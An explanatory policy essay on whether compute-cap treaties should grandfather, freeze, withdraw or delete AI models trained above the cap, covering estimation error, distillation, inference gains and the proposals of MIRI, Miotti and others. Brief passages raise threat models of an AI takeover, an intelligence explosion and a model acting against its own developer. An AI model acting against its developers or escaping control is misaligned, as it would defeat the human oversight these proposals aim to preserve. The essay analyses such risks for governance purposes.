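# Grandfathering or Rolling Back AI Models Trained Above a Compute Cap

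## Compute caps and the models already above them

A compute cap is a legal limit on the total computation a developer may use to train one AI model. Several proposed international agreements include one because their drafters want to stop or slow the development of AI systems they consider too dangerous to build. As of late 2026, no government has such a cap in force. The computation thresholds in enacted laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, trigger duties like reporting and testing but do not forbid training.

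Companies have already trained many models with more computation than the stricter proposed caps allow. A government that adopted one of these caps would have to decide what to do with those models. Exempting them because they were trained before the cap, either outright or on conditions, is called grandfathering. Rollback means ending their use or destroying them.

### Making a model and running it

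Current AI models consist mostly of weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model. Training sets the weights. In pre-training, the first and usually by far the largest stage, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights as it works through an enormous body of data. Post-training adjusts them further, for instance to make the model follow instructions or do better at a particular kind of task. Inference means running the finished model. When a user sends a question, the chips calculate an answer without changing the weights.

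People measure training computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single step of arithmetic. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, compares the total for a training run to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. The totals are so large that they appear as powers of ten, such as 10²⁴, which is a one followed by 24 zeros. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, need around a week to perform 10²² FLOP. At the same pace, those chips would need about two years for 10²⁴ and nearly two thousand years for 10²⁷.

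A cap on training limits the computation used to set a model's weights, but not the computation used to run the model afterward, called inference. One request takes very little computation, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that requests to a widely used system can add up to several orders of magnitude more computation than its training did. A company could serve a model at that scale for years without any of that computation counting toward the cap.

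What happens to existing models depends on what the agreement prohibits, not just on the number in the cap. Scher and colleagues propose prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so a run that ended before the agreement began would not be a breach. They concede that a model able to cause a catastrophe merely by running would also require controls on inference, which their framework largely leaves out. A treaty that prohibited the possession and use of systems above a threshold would immediately make every existing model above it unlawful.

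### The possible treatments

Under a full exemption, developers may keep selling access to old models, customers may keep using them, and anyone who has the weights may train them further. The cap then applies only to models that developers train from scratch. Because developers could still build a better model from an old one, some drafters exempt old models but limit further training. Scher and colleagues, for example, would let people keep running existing models but prohibit more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on any one of them.

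An exemption can also be temporary. Until it expires, developers and customers carry on as before, with or without a freeze, and then one of the harsher treatments applies. This gives users time to move to something else. Any exemption, temporary or permanent, also needs a cut-off date by which a model must have been trained or released to count as existing.

Custody takes the model out of ordinary use but preserves it. The weights are sealed or placed under the control of an outside body. The public loses access, and the developer keeps it only on the custodian's terms. Those terms might let named researchers run the model for a stated purpose, or let nobody run it.

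Withdrawal requires less of the developer than deletion does. The developer must stop offering the model and customers must stop using it, but the developer can keep the weights on its own machines. It could therefore restore the service quickly if the rule lapsed or if it decided to break the rule. Deletion requires every holder to destroy every copy, so nobody can run the model, study it or build on it afterwards. The cap makes deletion harder to reverse, because recreating the model would mean repeating a training run that is now illegal.

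Custody, withdrawal and deletion all require knowing where a model's weights are. That is plausible for a model kept only on its developer's servers, but much less so for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone could download. A government could also treat models differently, deleting a few and exempting the rest.

### How many models a cap would catch

The size of the problem depends on where the cap is set. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the thresholds in eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would prohibit training above a set total of compute. It gives that limit as 10²⁴ FLOP for Scher and colleagues, the lowest of the four, 10²⁵ for *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), and 10²⁷ for both *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre).

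The table compares these caps with published estimates of training compute for four models: DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and Grok 4 from xAI. Scher and colleagues cite the estimates for DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. The estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps public databases on AI development.

| Strict cap | Proposal | DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10²⁴) | gpt-oss-120b (5 × 10²⁴) | GPT-4 (about 2 × 10²⁵) | Grok 4 (about 5 × 10²⁶) |
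|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues | 3 times the cap | 5 times the cap | about 20 times the cap | about 500 times the cap |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | below | below | about twice the cap | about 50 times the cap |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | below | below | below | below, at about half the cap |

The middle row is less certain than the table suggests. Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10²⁵ as an example of the thresholds in regulatory proposals, above which models face closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten class it as a strict cap, though Koopmanschap is an author of both papers. In the bottom row, both proposals with a cap at 10²⁷ would also require a licence from 10²⁵ upwards, so GPT-4 and Grok 4 would avoid the ban but still be regulated. This raises a milder version of the same question, which is whether an old model needs a licence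 to keep running.

Other drafts fall in between. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Most of these thresholds mark the point where oversight begins, or where only a joint international laboratory may train models. The highest, from a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge, is an unconditional ban on training above that level.

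Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models were above 10²⁴ in mid-2025. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly announced models above 10²⁵, and another 22 that it thought were probably below that threshold but could not rule out. Its list stops in mid-2025, so it omits later releases. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028.

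The number of models falls quickly at higher thresholds. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, with 10 in its pessimistic scenario for AI investment and 80 in its optimistic one. There may be few or no models with a published estimate above 10²⁷. Epoch AI's summary of its findings lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run and puts the growth of training computation for leading language models at roughly five times a year, or a doubling about every five months. Grok 4 dates from July 2025 and was only one doubling short of the cap, so a company may already have passed 10²⁷ without announcing it.

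These counts understate the number of products a rule would affect. Epoch AI counts a base model and everything derived from it by post-training as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, share a single entry. An order to withdraw or delete models would have to cover each version that people use. The counts also include only publicly known models.

A model trained above the cap is not necessarily more capable than every model below it, so a cap may rule out an old model while permitting a newer, better one. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year. If that continued, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP about two years later using about a tenth of the computation, and stay within a cap of 10²⁴. Their draft restricts research to prevent this.

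### Establishing what a past training run used

Developers rarely publish the training compute figures needed to tell which models exceed a cap. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, only Inflection-2 has a total taken directly from its developer's announcement. Epoch had to work out the others from whatever details their developers had revealed.

Where a developer gives the number of weights and the amount of training data, the calculation is short. For a standard language model, training takes about six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one:

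total FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Epoch estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion weights, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. By the formula, that corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. When the numbers of weights and tokens are unknown, one can instead multiply the number of chips by their speed, the fraction of that speed actually used and the length of the run, which is roughly how Epoch arrived at its figure for GPT-4. Compute can also be estimated from the cost of training. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and from this Epoch derived a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold spread.

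When a company discloses nothing useful about a model's training compute, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's test scores. For each test, Epoch fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known, and reads off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. It then takes the median over all the tests. When Epoch tried the method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is reasonable for research but a problem for enforcing a legal cap. For example, Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵. A regulator who relied on that estimate to enforce a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have wrongly found the model over the limit. Epoch does not use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which spend extra compute on each answer, because their scores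 may relate differently to training compute.

The wider database has similar margins of error. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, entries labelled "confident" are accurate to within a factor of 3, "likely" ones to within 10 and "speculative" ones to within 30. The true value behind a "likely" estimate of 3 × 10²⁴ could therefore be well below a cap of 10²⁴. No plausible error would lower Grok 4's estimate by the factor of 500 needed to bring it down to that cap, but the margins matter a good deal for models just above it, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b.

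Even complete records would not settle every case, because there is no agreed way to count training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that the usual estimates cover only the final pre-training run and leave out trial runs and post-training. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP of pre-training and 2 × 10²³ FLOP of post-training would be under a cap of 10²⁴ if only pre-training counted, but over it if post-training were included. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether post-training, and even inference, should count towards a threshold. A treaty can easily set a definition for future models, but developers did not keep their past records with that definition in mind.

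*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* nevertheless lists the possibility of checking computation after training among the advantages of regulating by compute. That seems right where the developer cooperates, since logs, chip purchases and electricity bills would narrow the range of compute estimates far more than test scores can. Koopmanschap and Barten also describe two technical checks on runs that a developer has declared: cryptographic proof of the training, and repeating the work to see whether the result matches. Repeating a run that finished years before any treaty would require the original code, the data and saved intermediate versions of the weights, and a company may not have kept them all.

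How much it matters to know an existing model's training compute depends on how the rules treat that model. The freeze in the draft by Scher and colleagues applies to any model made before the agreement, whatever its size, so inspectors need to know when a model was made and how large the new training run is, but not how much compute was used to train the original model. If models above the cap must be withdrawn or deleted, that original total determines whether a company can keep its product, and the company that would lose the product has the best evidence of the total.

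## Letting existing models run but barring further training

Scher and colleagues offer the most detailed version of conditional grandfathering. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, because they fear that nobody could control it. Their main worry about existing models well below that level is that someone could train them into something stronger, so they would bar further training but let the models keep running.

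### How the freeze works

Under the draft, anyone may carry out a training run of up to 10²² FLOP without reporting it. For a larger run, the developer must submit the code, the data and an estimate of the computation in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. No one may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

The ban on further training of old models starts at 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for pre-training new ones. The draft defines post-training to include any training of an AI created before the agreement took effect, so the lower limit would apply even if a company resumed an old model's original pre-training on the same sort of data.

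Running an old model would need no approval, but any large service would have to use chip​s that inspectors can check. Within 120 days, governments would have to find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and bring it into a declared facility. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Companies could keep their data centres and their customers. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of the draft, a facility would have to close if inspectors could not verify what its chips were doing.

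Another version of the text is more lenient about approvals. *Article IV* of the treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats 30 days without a reply from the authority as consent, unless the authority asks for more time.

### Why leave old models in use

The case for the freeze depends on the judgement that existing models are safe enough to keep running. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models below it to be safe with current methods, and because it leaves a margin for better algorithms. Existing models above the cap have used up some of that margin, but as of November 2025 Scher and colleagues did not consider them catastrophically dangerous. If that judgement still holds, withdrawing those models would deprive users of a lot and remove little risk, since the danger would come mostly from models that nobody has trained yet.

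Barring further training while letting existing models run is also easier to enforce than withdrawing them. Many existing models have published weights, and Scher and colleagues think governments cannot stop people from using them. Governments can stop large modifications, because these require many chips running for a long time. An order to withdraw old models would in practice restrict the companies that had kept their weights private, while people continued to use open models of similar size.

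The drafters also describe their plan as a compromise between political viability and effectiveness. They already ask governments to restrict research, monitor chips and forgo stronger models, potentially for decades. If people could keep the services they use now, fewer would have an immediate reason to oppose the agreement. The draft cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which navies scrapped dozens of ships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have, but the draft does not require anyone to scrap models.

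The compromise would make it easier to break the agreement quickly. Scher and colleagues accept this for chips: a country with no AI chips or factories might need a decade or more to build them, while a country that still had its chips could start at once. Keeping the weights would save a violator more time, because it could resume training from its best old model. MIRI's summary describes a 12-month notice period for leaving the agreement, during which the other members could act to remove the departing state's capacity to build superintelligence, but a government that meant to cheat would not give notice.

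### How much training the limit allows

DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a further run of 10²³ FLOP would add 2.5% to its original training compute, while the same run would add 0.02% to Grok 4's. The last column of the table shows how much computation it would take to add 15%.

| Model | Original training (FLOP) | 10²³ FLOP as a share of it | 15% of it (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
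| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3% | 4.5 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 2.5% | 6 × 10²³ |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2% | 7.5 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 0.5% | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.02% | 7.5 × 10²⁵ |

The 15% figure comes from Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, who wanted to know when fine-tuning a finished model amounts to making a more capable one. They were writing about thresholds that trigger legal duties, but the question is the same for a ban. They started from a published scaling law, in which a model's error at predicting text falls as training computation rises, roughly in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.15. The error varies by about 1% by chance, so they looked for the extra computation that would reduce it by 2%:

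0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is 14.4% more computation, rounded up to 15%. A single permitted run would always fall short of 15%, since 10²³ FLOP is at most a tenth of the original training compute of any model above the cap. By the same formula, the 2.5% allowed for DeepSeek-R1 would cut its error by about 0.4%, which is less than the chance variation. The limit therefore looks tight enough to stop a company from simply continuing pre-training.

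The limit gives less protection against training aimed at particular skills. Pistillo and Villalobos note that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% as much computation as pre-training, and they cite a technique that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original computation. For DeepSeek-R1, that would be 4 × 10²¹ to 4 × 10²² FLOP, which is well within the limit and partly below the reporting threshold. For Grok 4, it would be at least 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which the draft forbids. A fixed limit is therefore much stricter for the largest models, which are also the ones a drafter would most want to freeze.

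DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. Rounded estimates of the two models' training compute differ by 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times what the draft would allow. Rounding could explain nearly all of that gap, so the comparison is weak evidence. But if more than a tenth of the gap is real, the freeze would have prevented DeepSeek from making R1 from V3 in one run.

### Repeated runs

Scher and colleagues set the limit for each run and do not specify whether the compute from successive runs on the same model is added together. Ten runs of just under 10²³ FLOP would add almost 25% to DeepSeek-R1's training compute, well past the 15% mark. Inspectors would have to approve each run and could refuse the later ones.

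Training runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. Someone with sixteen H100 chips, the most anyone could keep outside a declared facility, could do one such run a week and add 15% to DeepSeek-R1's training compute in about 60 weeks. Adding 15% to Grok 4's would take the same chips more than 140 years, so the exemption matters only for models fairly close to the cap.

Pistillo and Villalobos would close such gaps by adding up all the fine-tuning a model has received. Under the freeze, each old model and everything derived from it would share a single allowance of 10²³ FLOP. The total would be hard to track for models with published weights. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024, and no one keeps a running total of the computation used to make them.

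Regulators would also have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Developers can enlarge a trained model and continue training it. Pistillo and Villalobos call this model expansion and estimate that it saves between 20% and 76% of the computation. If regulators accepted the enlarged model as new, its limit would rise from 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Distillation

A developer can also use an old model without changing its weights. In distillation, the developer trains a new model (the student) on the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). Under the draft, the student counts as a new model, so its training could use up to 10²⁴ FLOP.

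Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing a model in this way can cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by up to about a factor of ten. If so, a student trained at the cap could match a model trained from scratch with 10²⁵ FLOP. This estimate is rough. In one set of experiments, the best students needed 60% less computation than ordinary training, a 2.5-fold saving, while another group reported a 50-fold one. Most of the models were small by current standards, and Pistillo and Villalobos caution that the experimenters had not set out to measure these savings.

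Letting old models run keeps this route open to anyone who can buy access to them. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest regulating a student whenever its teacher is above the threshold, however little computation the student used. Under the freeze, this could mean holding students of above-cap models to the 10²³ limit. They also suggest allowing for the tenfold saving when counting a student's computation, which leads to the same limit because a tenth of 10²⁴ is 10²³.

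The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues already includes rules that could do much to prevent distillation. Developers of training runs above 10²² FLOP must show inspectors their training data and may use only techniques on an approved list, so the agreement's technical body could exclude distillation from that list. Inspectors would still need to recognise data that came from another model. Student models trained with less than 10²² FLOP would not be checked, but even if distillation cut the compute they needed tenfold, they would only match models trained with 10²³ FLOP, which is well under the cap.

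### Gains without training

An old model can also improve when its users use more computation for each answer, such as by having it reason for longer or generate many answers and picking the best. Pistillo and Villalobos report that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference computation than is efficient usually substitutes for about 100 times more training. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times more can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training.

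If the first of these exchange rates held for current models, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could perform like one trained with 10²⁷, though each answer would cost at least 100 times as much. That is too expensive for most everyday use, but it may not be for a research project or a cyberattack, the uses that a drafter worried about catastrophe has most reason to consider.

The freeze does not stop existing models from improving through techniques that leave their weights unchanged, such as prompting. The draft's definition of frontier methods, which affects its restrictions on research, also excludes these techniques. Scher and colleagues describe the growing use of inference as an early sign that large-scale training may become less important, and warn that a major advance in the use of inference or fine-tuning would endanger the agreement. Their technical body could respond to better fine-tuning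 by lowering the training limits, and its director could do so immediately for 30 days if waiting posed a security risk. Lower training limits would not help against better use of inference.

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend taking inference into account when applying compute thresholds. That suits a threshold that triggers reporting, but it is awkward for a ban on training, because a finished model could exceed the threshold just by attracting users. A limit on the computation spent on each task would address the problem more directly. But it would require inspectors to examine how people use an old model, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on inference would be more invasive than controls on training.

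### The pacing proposals of November 2026

Several prominent proposals in November 2026 aimed to slow AI development without stopping it, an approach their supporters call pacing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish how they divide their computation between activities, have an independent auditor check the figures, and then move computation away from making models more capable. In the paper's illustrative example, the share for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, so existing models would get more than twice as much computation as before.

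Larsen and Dean treat inference for customers as harmless only while it stays separate from training. If a company trains on its customers' exchanges with a model, or on paraphrases of them, they count the computation behind those exchanges as capabilities work. This addresses part of the distillation problem, at least within one company.

They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. They think this most likely would not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to prepare something more durable. They name two plans that could follow the cap. One of these, Plan S, is MIRI's agreement, so the freeze could follow their plan without interrupting the use of old models.

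The plan depends on honest accounting. On a website of the same title, Dean and Larsen (2026) accept that a company could label capabilities work as something else or move it to outside computers. They argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If the cap is a share of a company's current computation, it also loosens as the company adds chips. A company that cut capabilities work from 64% to 15% of its computation could do as much of that work as before once it had slightly more than four times as many chips.

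In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He cites the benefits of AI, the danger of authoritarian states building it first, and his belief that companies can build it safely. He proposes five principles for legislation, which cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, speed limits on AI systems improving themselves, and the pace of the frontier. None of them is a rule for withdrawing models already in use, though released models would face requirements such as risk assessments.

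Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in his newsletter thezvi, replies that Amodei's point about authoritarian states seems to concern a pause that China would not join. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement of that kind, so Amodei's answer matters more for their draft than his objection to a pause by one side.

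In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, propose limiting capability instead of computation. They would limit how far superintelligence may exceed people and have developers show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They prefer to measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. A week earlier, Pachocki (2026) had argued for perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a way to compare models from different developers.

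Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability, but settled on computation because nobody can predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. Evaluators can test an existing model's capability without reconstructing how its developer trained it. A treaty could therefore cap new training by computation and make each existing model's exemption depend on tests. Perplexity alone would be a poor test because it does not directly measure what a model can achieve with long reasoning at inference.

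Altman and Brockman do not discuss deployed models. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they also do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. If the first limit were above the best model in use, no deployed model would need an exemption. Altman's earlier remarks suggest he was thinking mainly of future models. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he argued in September that safety rules had concentrated on the deployment of finished models and should now turn to their development.

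### The advantage to existing companies

An exemption lets the owners of old models offer a product that newcomers may not make. Under the MIRI draft, xAI could keep selling Grok 4, while a new company could train with at most a five-hundredth of the computation used for Grok 4. Even if training methods kept improving at their past rate, the newcomer would need about six years to catch up, and the draft's limits on research are meant to slow that improvement. The exemption also conflicts with the principle, which Pistillo and Villalobos defend, that the law should treat equally capable models equally.

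Inc. Russia reports that Altman said in a podcast interview that the main difficulty is finding a way to slow down without letting the largest developers use regulation to shut out competitors, and without it looking like collusion. He added that some people may be using real risks, knowingly or not, as an argument for concentrating control of AI in a few companies.

The reply is that the freeze removes more of the leading companies' advantage than it preserves. Much of that advantage comes from being able to afford larger training runs than anyone else, and the cap would rule those runs out. The companies could still sell their old models but could improve them only slightly. A newcomer could also offer DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, and fine-tune them within the same 10²³ limit.

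How well this answers the objection depends on the gap between the best private models and the best open ones. If the gap is small, owning an exempt model is worth little, because customers can get something similar elsewhere. If it is large, the freeze would keep the leaders ahead for as long as the cap lasted, unless governments also made them sell access to competitors on fair terms.

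## Withdrawing or deleting existing models

Rollback would remove the owners' advantage by taking the old models away from them too. Instead of requiring deletion, a government could require a developer only to stop offering a model to the public. According to Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence*, Anthropic had to do this with its Fable 5 and Mythos models when US export controls barred foreign nationals from using them. The government could also forbid the developer to use the model internally, for instance to write code or generate training data.

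The case for rollback has four premises, which vary in strength and support different measures. If the cap marks the point where AI becomes dangerous, the models already above it are dangerous. An exempt model can speed up research and supply training data for new models that stay under the cap. An exemption rewards the countries that trained such models first, so others may refuse to join. If governments never act against existing models, developers may doubt that they will act against later ones.

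### Where danger begins

A government that bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP because the resulting models would be too dangerous needs a reason to tolerate Grok 4, which was trained with about 500 times that much compute, since a model isn't safer for having been finished before the treaty. A rule without exceptions is also easier to defend in public than one that lets the fastest companies keep models that other companies are forbidden to build.

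This argument fails if the drafters set the cap below the level they fear. Scher and colleagues did this because nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous model, so a model that exceeds their cap is not necessarily dangerous. People have also used and tested the existing models, so there is less uncertainty about them than about models that nobody has trained yet.

There is still some uncertainty about what old models can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of them. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, warns that new techniques for running models could drastically change the capabilities of existing ones. It proposes limits on publishing such techniques rather than withdrawing the models.

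The premise fits better where the drafters think the cap is close to the amount of compute at which models become dangerous. Stop AI, an American protest group, wants a first limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly what GPT-4 took to train. It argues that a model as general as GPT-4 could in principle lead to AI that automates AI research, and from there to superintelligence. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and did not lead to either in the following three years, which is evidence against setting the limit there. It is much weaker evidence about models trained with far more computation.

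The right measure for a dangerous model depends on the danger. Ending public access would prevent most misuse by customers, but it would do little to prevent theft of the weights or stop the model from acting against its own developer. Those dangers call for ending internal use as well, and for either deleting the weights or storing them very securely.

### Help with research

An old model that is otherwise harmless could still help researchers get around the cap. Scher and colleagues write that if an AI could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, because it could help find more efficient algorithms that make up for the limits on hardware. Whether their agreement can safely leave old models running therefore depends on how much those models speed up research. In 2025 they already cited claims by large technology companies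 that AI wrote a substantial fraction of the companies' code. In the abstract of the version published in July 2026, they still promise to preserve access to "current, safe AI applications".

At the past rate of algorithmic progress, a developer would need about six years to match Grok 4 within the cap. If help from old models doubled that pace, so that the required computation fell ninefold each year instead of threefold, the developer would need less than three years.

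Inspectors would enforce the draft's restrictions on research partly by interviewing researchers and encouraging whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues consider this practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. It would be less practical if a handful of people could use many copies of an old model to do the same work.

This is the best argument for ending a developer's internal use. Ending only the public service could backfire, since the company could use the chips that had served its customers for its own research. A government could instead ban the use of old models for AI research and permit everything else, but enforcing that would require the same intrusive inspections as a limit on inference. Deletion would end internal use more thoroughly, provided no one kept a secret copy.

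Deleting a model would not remove the text it had already generated. A developer could generate a huge collection of text before the deadline, delete the weights as ordered, and then train new models on that text. Preventing this would require a rule that covers the new models.

### Counting all the computation behind a model

A causal-history rule would count all the computation that went into a model, including the training of any base model the developer started from and of any model that wrote some of the training data. It would also count the training of any models used to make those models, as far back as the rule's starting date.

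Suppose a company spends 5 × 10²³ FLOP training a new model on text written by Grok 4. This run would use half the compute that the MIRI draft permits. The tenfold adjustment that Pistillo and Villalobos suggest for distillation would raise the count to 5 × 10²⁴, five times the cap. A causal-history rule would add the compute used to train Grok 4, bringing the total to about 500 times the cap.

The rule would be hard to apply to ordinary data, because the internet now contains so much AI-written text that almost any recent collection of web pages would bring in computation from models above the cap. One version of the rule includes a safe harbour for developers who start from random weights and use only data that provably existed before September 2021. They do not have to account for anything else. Developers who wanted newer data would have to trace its origins, which is often impossible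 for text from the web.

This version might also apply to old models that nobody trains any further. It forbids executing computations whose total is above a threshold. Read literally, that total includes the compute used to train a model when someone runs it, so a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would bar anyone from running Grok 4. Exceptions would need a supermajority of an expert board and the unanimous consent of the participating countries. But the inspection provisions are about training runs, so a narrower reading would let people keep running old models. Under either reading, the owner could keep the weights.

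The rule deals with training data better than with research help. If a researcher uses an old model to invent a better algorithm and then trains a new model from scratch on old data, the safe harbour would apply and the old model's computation would not count.

### Countries without such models

A government with no above-cap models of its own might see an exemption as a way for the United States and China to keep what they deny to everyone else. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is a precedent for such a bargain, since it let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons while the other members promised not to acquire any. It has 191 parties, so most governments were willing to accept unequal terms. But India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined, left and built them too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge these failures and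 argue that even one would be too many for an agreement on superintelligence.

They rely on other incentives to get countries to join. Members would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while countries outside the agreement would face export controls on AI chips and possibly sanctions. An exemption might even encourage countries to join if it came with a promise of access to the exempt models.

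Rollback would make the agreement less attractive to the countries it needs most. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. They list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their plan, even though the plan would let American companies keep running their best models. Deleting those models would make the loss greater. China would lose models too, since DeepSeek-V3 is also above 10²⁴ FLOP, but it would have less of a lead to give up.

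If other countries mainly resent the commercial advantage, withdrawing the models from public use would remove most of it. If they fear that the leading states will use old models for military planning or intelligence, the governments of those states and their contractors would have to stop using the models too. A country that did not trust them to stop would want the weights deleted and proof of the deletion, which is difficult to provide.

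### Whether governments would enforce the cap later

If governments exempt old models because too many people depend on them, a company that breaks the cap might expect the same treatment. It could train a model in secret, get it into wide use and then argue that withdrawing it would do too much damage.

A clearly limited exemption would make that gamble less attractive. *Article IV* points out that the Washington Naval Treaty listed by name the ships its members had to scrap. An AI treaty could likewise list the models it exempts, making any other model above the cap illegal from the start. Inspectors would then not have to reconstruct how much computation went into each old model. A withdrawal order could itself damage confidence in enforcement if many people ignored it, as they probably would with models whose weights they had already downloaded.

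The worry about enforcement is a better argument for being able to withdraw models than for withdrawing all of them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that governments prepare and regularly test emergency plans for stopping the spread of a dangerous model, for instance by disconnecting customers' software from it. The tests would give developers some reason to believe that governments could act, and customers could have their service back after each test.

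### Who has called for rollback

Few authors defend deleting existing models, but Stop AI does. In an undated proposal, it demands that governments immediately destroy every neural network trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and then slowly phase out all those above 10¹² FLOP. The lower limit looks like a mistake. A single H100 chip can perform 10¹² operations in about a thousandth of a second, so almost every neural network in use would be over the limit. Stop AI compares the figure to the power of IBM's Watson computer, which suggests that the group confused total operations with operations per second.

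The group may also have dropped this demand. It elected a new leader in late 2025 and has softened its message since. Morgan (2026), in *Inside the AI resistance*, describes its goal as a permanent international ban on developing AI that equals or surpasses people, and does not mention destroying existing models.

Miotti's treaty could have much the same effect, although its abstract describes the main provision as a ban on development. Its article on obligations would have states prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above 10²⁴ FLOP for civilian and military purposes, with no exemption for existing models. Owners could not keep the weights or transfer them, so they would have little choice but to delete them.

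Miotti also expects governments to lower the limit as algorithms improve. If they cut it by two-thirds each year, it would be about 4 × 10²² FLOP after three years, and many models that developers had trained legally under the first limit would become illegal to possess. Governments would then have to roll back models repeatedly. *A Narrow Path*, Miotti's later plan with colleagues, sets a cap a thousand times higher than the treaty's.

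Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead called in TIME in March 2023 for shutting down the large clusters of chips and setting a ceiling on training computation that would come down over time. The ceiling alone would affect only new training, but shutting down the clusters would end most large AI services, even if the weights were not deleted.

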